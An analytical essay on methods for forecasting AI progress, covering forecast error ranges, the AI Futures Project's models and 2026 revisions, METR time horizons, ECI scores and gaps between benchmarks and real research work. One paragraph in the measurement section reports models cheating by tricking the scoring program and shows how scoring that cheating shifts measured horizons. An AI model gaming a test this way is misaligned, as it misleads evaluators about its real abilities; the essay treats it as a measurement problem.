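A forecast's range should account for every source of error, but forecasters rarely manage this. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of this range is 11.5 times the bottom. Their interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 capability units a year, would alone produce a ratio of 11.4 after three years. The forecast range therefore seems to cover uncertainty about the value of a fixed slope but almost no other source of error,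 such as a change in slope or a mistake in converting capability to time horizons.

### How correlation widens a forecast

A forecast for several years adds up the yearly rates, so its uncertainty depends on whether fast years tend to cluster. Suppose each year's rate has a standard deviation of σ, and rates k years apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, so the correlation shrinks by the same proportion with each additional year between them.

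The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Over n years there are n variances, each equal to σ². There are also n − k pairs of years that are k years apart. Each pair has a covariance of σ²ρᵏ and counts twice. This gives

variance of n years' progress = σ²[n + 2Σ(n − k)ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

The results below are for five years with a mean of 15 points a year and σ = 5. The ranges assume a normal distribution.

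| Correlation between one year and the next | Expected total | Standard deviation | 90 per cent range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75 | 11 | 57 to 93 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 17 | 48 to 102 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 34 to 116 |

Correlation between rates over time does not change the expected total progress, but it can more than double the width of the range. It extends the range of arrival dates more on the late side, because a persistently slow rate delays a milestone by much more than a persistently fast rate brings it forward. For a milestone 75 points away, the 90 per cent range is roughly 4 to 6 years with no correlation and 3 to 11 years with a correlation of 1.

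Many forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with random inputs and counts the outcomes. Forecasters who draw a new rate for every year assume zero correlation between years, so fast and slow years largely cancel out. Drawing a single rate for each run instead assumes a correlation of 1. People often choose between these methods for convenience when they write the code, although the choice can affect the forecast more than any other setting.

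Kokotajlo also mentions the option of giving each year some chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. If that chance is 20 per cent and each new slope is an independent draw from the same distribution, the correlation between one year's slope and the next year's is 0.8, and the standard deviation in the example becomes 21 points.

Even someone who thinks yearly rates are unrelated shouldn't use the narrowest range, because nobody knows the average rate exactly. If the average of 15 points a year comes from four unrelated years, its standard error is 2.5 points a year, which adds up to 12.5 points over five years. Combined with yearly variation, this gives the five-year total a standard deviation of 17 points, the same as if the average were known and yearly rates had a correlation of 0.5. Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs also includes the uncertainty in the average.

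### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model predicts, among other things, when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The simplest version starts from METR's trend and keeps the rate constant:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The full model links time horizons to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the rate can change when the inputs do. Time horizons grow more slowly if growth in chips or staff slows, and faster if AI helps with research, through the feedback described in the previous section. In the model, each doubling of the horizon can also take less effective compute than the last. The argument is that AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would mean an infinite horizon, and exponential growth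 never reaches infinity.

The simulations vary the model's settings from run to run, so a run with a short doubling time is fast from the start. This makes the implied correlation between earlier and later rates of progress closer to 1 than to 0. The model produces wide ranges, but it has no obvious way to represent a lasting slowdown or speed-up with an outside cause.

Most criticism of an earlier model focused on the accelerating curve. The project had published that model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might become superintelligent. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal argued that the forecasts had serious flaws, most of which remained after an update that June. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, agreed that the curve was poorly justified.

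In the earlier model, the accelerating version made each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting level. Going from 4 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 4.3T. Reaching 167 hours from 15 milliseconds, a starting level nearly a million times lower, takes 9.3T, only about twice as long. Today's level ought to matter much more than that, so this is a serious objection. The best defence is that the 10 per cent figure was a guess about acceleration from today's level, and nobody should apply it to a much weaker AI.

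A commenter on titotal's critique suspected that the model counted some progress twice, because better algorithms both accelerated the curve and sped up research. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the accelerating curve hardly affected the result and that a faster exponential would have caused less trouble. With the earlier model's settings at their medians, a superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 under the accelerating curve and in September 2028 under the exponential. That 20-month gap is large for a forecast of two to three years.

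When the project rebuilt the model in December 2025, the equivalent date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from weaker effects of AI on research before full automation. The old model assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, so AI that doubled research output would double the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated AI's help in the intermediate years. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did including the computing power needed for experiments. Updated estimates of the horizon trend and other parameters added the remaining year. Most of the revision therefore came from the project's changed understanding of how rates change, and little from new measurements.

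### The revisions of 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the fast trend since 2024 was temporary, because reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing as quickly as it had from its low base. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

Three months later, Kokotajlo had moved towards the faster rate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that his co-author Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend, and METR's new task suite had made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80 per cent success horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

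The change in the rate probably mattered most. Suppose an exponential trend had ten doublings left before the revisions. They would take 55 months at 5.5 months each, but 40 months at 4 months each. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by about another 6 months.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the model less dependent on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or how strongly the trend should accelerate. The project now favours coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1.

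Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

There is little evidence for the doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

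The current level of uplift is even less certain than the rate. METR's trial found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives 33 months if the true figure is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4, as in Anthropic's survey.

The project also extrapolated revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

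A less visible change fixed an error that can occur in any model with feedback. The old version estimated how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs by assuming that people were doing all the research. Suppose the horizon doubled three times in a year when effective compute really grew by 1.2 units because AI was helping, but the model assumed 1.0. The model would estimate that ten more doublings needed 3.3 units when they really needed 4. It would then simulate future growth with AI's help included and predict that those doublings would take 2.8 years instead of 3.3. The stronger the feedback already is, the larger this error becomes.

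The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, an arrival later than forecast won't by itself show that the model was wrong.

### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to allow a comparison between predicted and actual rates of progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

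The project averaged over categories rather than individual predictions, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Treating every prediction equally raises the pace to 75 per cent by the mean and 84 per cent by the median.

Individual results varied even more. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the prediction of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

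The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends heavily on which curve is treated as the forecast. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run where superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

The low grade for uplift, 17 per cent, is also misleading because it mostly reflects a revised estimate of the starting level, as one of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts. The AI Futures Project had set early-2025 uplift too high because METR's trial of AI coding tools, which found that they slowed developers down, hadn't come out yet. By late 2025, uplift was about where the project had originally thought it was at the start of the year. For example, if the project first put uplift at 1.3 and later decided that it had really risen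 from 1.1 to 1.3, progress measured from the old starting point would be zero.

By August 2026, the estimated pace was 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. If it averaged 65 per cent from April to December 2025 and 80 per cent over the whole period to August 2026, progress in the last seven months must have been almost exactly as fast as predicted. But the August estimate left out some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and split the uplift measure in two, so some of the increase may come from these changes.

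The AI 2027 team's median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so a pace below 100 per cent doesn't mean that those forecasts were too early by that amount. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly everyone on the team saw the scenario's timing as close to the most likely year. Their forecasts also had a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the most likely year. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

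### Level, rate or change of rate

The AI Digest survey is a broader test because hundreds of people answered the same questions. Most expected AI to advance quickly, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The author calculated the last column in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages.

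| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The typical forecast was good, but gains on individual benchmarks ranged from half to nearly twice what forecasters expected. They seem to have predicted the overall rate of progress better than its variation across tasks.

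Some of this accuracy may be luck. The best known FrontierMath score was 2 per cent when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 24 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent was almost exactly right whichever score the forecaster started from, but starting from 2 per cent meant expecting more than four times the gain in log-odds.

The revenue forecast fell short both because the survey's starting figure was too low and because respondents underestimated growth. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents therefore expected 3.4-fold growth, while revenue grew 4.75-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the starting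 figure accounts for 48 per cent of the error and the growth rate for 52 per cent.

Over longer periods, most of the forecast error comes from the rate, because an error in the starting level stays the same size while an error in the rate accumulates. If revenue growth had exceeded the forecast by the same factor for three years, the starting figure would have accounted for only 24 per cent of the error.

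Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when AI would match the human brain's training requirements, with a median date of 2050. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well but expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Her 30 per cent estimate came mainly from progress on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

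The hardest errors to avoid come from changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues' September 2024 forecast missed the speed-up from reasoning models, and Kokotajlo made the opposite mistake in December 2025, expecting a slowdown that hadn't come by the following spring. A forecaster can allow for such changes by setting the correlation in the variance formula between zero and one, but the published records are too short to estimate its value.

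## Reference points for a forecast, and where they fail

Kokotajlo's August forecast started from three reference points, which are quantities that a forecaster treats as known. The uplift of 2 for current coding tools is the level at a particular date, the uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder is a fixed point on the uplift scale, and the doubling time of 5 months is a past rate that he expects to continue. Each can be wrong in a different way, so a forecaster has to check them separately.

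### What each kind needs

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the whole scale depends on its estimate of the gap between those two models. If new results made the estimated gap 10 per cent wider relative to the gaps between other models, it would still count as 20 points, but a frontier that had appeared to rise at 15 points a year would now appear to rise at 13.6.

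The reference point for time horizons is human working time, which works only if people have done the tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Nathan Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

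If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, errors in the human times could distort the growth rate of AI's horizon as well as its level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this without more data. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. A measured rise in AI's horizon from one hour to eight would then be four doublings, not three.

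In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that any scale of AI capability has equal steps. He argues that a higher score shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, a forecaster can still predict when the frontier will reach a given ECI score, but can't assume that a 15-point gain next year will matter as much as last year's 15-point gain.

A forecast with a good reference point can still be wrong if it assumes the wrong rate of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the guesses in Cotra's 2020 report about how much computing power human-level AI would need have held up well, but her forecast date now looks about twenty years too late.

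A capability level used as a reference point needs a date, a model version and an error range. In January 2026, Cotra started her forecast from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

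METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the starting point of Cotra's forecast, and the top is well above her 80th percentile for December, 40 hours. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. That proved a reasonable reading, but this one measurement could not establish it.

To forecast from a past rate, a forecaster needs a suitable set of similar cases. The forecaster should choose them before seeing which ones did well, and should keep the ones that stalled. For a single AI developer, the obvious comparison is with other developers, but the developer's own record is also available.

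### Combining a developer's rate with the field's

Shrinkage combines the two by moving the developer's measured rate part of the way towards the field's:

forecast = field rate + B × (own rate − field rate)

B = true variance between developers ÷ (true variance between developers + noise variance)

B is the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between developers. If measurement were perfect, B would be 1 and the forecaster would use the developer's own rate. If all developers were equally fast, B would be 0.

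In an illustrative case, the field gains 15 points a year, developers' true yearly rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around that figure, and each measured level has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance of the true rates is 3², or 9. A gain is the difference between two levels, so its noise variance is 2 × 1.5², or 4.5. Converting a two-month gain to a yearly rate multiplies the gain by 6 and its noise variance by 36.

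| Measured gain | Rate per year | Noise variance | B | Forecast per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 points in a year | 20 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 18.3 |
| 8 points in two months | 48 | 162 | 0.05 | 16.7 |

The developer with the burst looks more than twice as fast but gets the lower forecast, because two months of data are almost useless for estimating its pace. They reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about its true rate only from 3 points a year to 2.9. A full year of data would reduce it to 1.7.

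The formula shrinks the rate but not the level. An 8-point gain has an error of only about 2.1 points, so most of it is probably real, and the developer may well keep it, as Anthropic kept its jump at Mythos Preview.

The forecast depends heavily on the inputs. A measurement error of 1.5 points is too low for some models. The interval for Claude 3 Opus, from 118 to 131, suggests an error of 3 or 4 points. With an error of 3.5, the forecast after a year at 20 points falls from 18.3 to 16.3. Real but temporary variation also counts as noise when the aim is to predict next year's rate. If a developer's yearly rate varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 5, B falls to 0.23 and the forecast to 16.2, even with a measurement error of 1.5 points.

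The true spread between developers is the hardest input to estimate. Luck in one year shouldn't carry over to the next, so the covariance between developers' gains in successive years gives a rough estimate of the variance that lasts. By the author's calculation, the six developers with ECI gains for both 2024 and 2025 have a covariance of about 12.8, which implies a spread of 3.6 points. Without Meta and Mistral, the spread falls to 1.6. With the original measurement error, those two estimates give forecasts of 18.7 and 16.7.

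Shrinkage also assumes that the forecaster didn't pick the developer because of its burst. With eight developers and six two-month periods in a year, there are 48 chances for a lucky result, and the luckiest will look impressive. The formula can also make a forecast too low. If a developer's AI really had begun to speed up the developer's research, its progress might lie far outside the normal spread, and the formula would pull the forecast back towards the rest of the field.

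### When the measurement changes

The tests themselves also change, which adds to the problem of an error of a point or two. By spring 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Longer tasks make the estimates more precise, but they are expensive. METR's January suite more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

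METR added much longer tasks in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A rate calculated from that week-long level and one of METR's January levels would be unreliable, because the two come from different sets of tasks.

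The software that runs the test can change the result even when the tasks stay the same. When METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with one called Inspect, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. A forecaster with only those two models would have estimated very different rates, because the growth from one to the other was 0.4 doublings on Vivaria and 1.1 on Inspect. Much of this difference may be random variation between runs, since METR found that the new software had little effect overall.

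The software can matter more on other tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9 per cent with a version adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Corrections cause the same difficulty. METR published its January horizons before it corrected its fitting procedure in March 2026. If a correction lowers the newest horizon by a fifth and leaves the older ones unchanged, it removes about a third of a doubling. At a doubling time of four months, that is more than five weeks of progress.

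Refitting an index can distort rates measured over short periods just as much. A 1.4-point error, the size of the revision to Claude Opus 5's AECI score, would change a rate measured over two months by more than 8 points a year.

Testers also have to decide how to score cheating, such as when a model tricks the scoring program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons, depending on how METR scores its cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those attempts, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. With b = 1 in METR's curve, which is about right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizons are 5.3, 8 and 12 hours, so the highest is more than double the lowest.

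### Release dates and working time

A forecaster who knows only the released models may start from the wrong level. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations a version of Mythos Preview that was much stronger than an early one. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people tested the early version and concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the April version 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead.

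The choice of models also affects the rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data on Anthropic in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. That change in slope is smaller than METR's 1.9 and would give a lower forecast for the following years.

A rate of progress measured on unreleased models applies to released ones only while the delay before release stays the same. That delay can change abruptly, as when OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

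OpenAI also tracks progress on its own version of the ECI. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024. The figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is not evidence of a speed-up.

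Yearly rates are comparable only if each year contains a similar amount of work, and in 2026 that was no longer true. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. If a developer gains 15 points in a year but stops training for six weeks, it gained them in 46 weeks of training, which is about 17 points per full year. But its researchers can keep developing ideas during the pause and use them afterwards, so its normal pace is probably between 15 and 17.

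Effort was also growing quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at the company's list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending began to climb steeply in late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A month's work in October therefore included far more AI labour than a month's work in spring. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

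The effects of extra spending can be mistaken for those of a more capable model. The number of serious software vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model rather than more searching. In the code of curl, a widely used tool that other AI systems had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

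### Whether benchmark rates carry over to real work

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, a rare series on real work. Its *Research acceleration* compares March with October 2026 for tasks in two length ranges. The last two rows of the table give the author's rough conversion of these estimates into time horizons. The conversion uses METR's curve and treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

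| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

Naam argued in November 2026 that such data contradict the famous charts of AI progress. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes on Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes on OpenAI's. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data imply because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in agents' tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose slowly from June to October.

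If the gap were constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark but progress at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of some 20 months at a doubling time of four months. Researchers expected part of this gap, because METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Accounting for a full tenfold difference would leave a factor of 3.3, or a lag of about seven months.

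A growing gap would be much more serious for forecasters, but the evidence for one depends on which success rate is used. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles every 5 months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changes. On METR's tasks, the two had grown at almost the same rate. They differ here because success improved more on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve relating success to task length, which raised the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are also the least reliable in the table, because they are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks used to estimate them.

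The right threshold depends on the use. A researcher who checks every result may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to run agents unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80 per cent. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 per cent a low bar and points out the lack of data at 95 or 99 per cent.

The best reply to Naam is that the tasks may have changed, as OpenAI warns. If staff handed over messier work as the models improved, the success rates understate progress. But staff may also have learned what agents do well and chosen those tasks, which would make the rates overstate it.

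The effect could be large, because success varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. That difference is 2.4 in log-odds, more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks from March to October. A moderate shift from one kind of work to another could therefore hide several months of progress or be mistaken for it.

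OpenAI's September success charts also left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI then changed its method for the November report, so the two reports do not form a continuous series.

Forecasts from before Naam's article also count against the idea that people generally overestimate AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress. But forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate it on research work.

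METR's own results on open-ended tasks support Naam on the level of ability. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR has also compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR looked for the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better value only below that budget. The estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, while people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

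These tests give little evidence about the rate of improvement. On the speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively. AI clearly improved, but two increases from roughly zero aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. For now, forecasters have good reason to assume that AI starts from a much lower level on real research than on benchmarks, but weaker reason to assume that it improves much more slowly.

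### What to state alongside a reference point

A forecaster who starts from an ECI score should give the model, the edition of the index, the error range and the date, and should say whether that date is when the model finished training or when it was released. A forecaster who starts from a time horizon should also give the success rate, the task suite and the rule for handling cheating, and should say how many of the tasks near that length people have completed, because a 16-hour horizon based on estimated human times is a weaker starting point than a one-hour horizon based on measured ones.

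A forecaster who uses a rate should give its first and last dates and explain why the period starts where it does. If the forecast combines a developer's own rate with the field's, it should include B and the variances used to calculate it, so that a reader who thinks rates vary more between developers can recalculate the result.

The forecast should also state what it assumes about effort. A forecast of 60 points at 15 points a year gives four years only if budgets keep growing as they did when the developer was gaining 15 points a year, and if the developer doesn't pause training for longer than it did then. If it pauses for an extra six months without progress, the same forecast gives four and a half years, and reaching the milestone on that later date is not evidence that the forecast rate was wrong.
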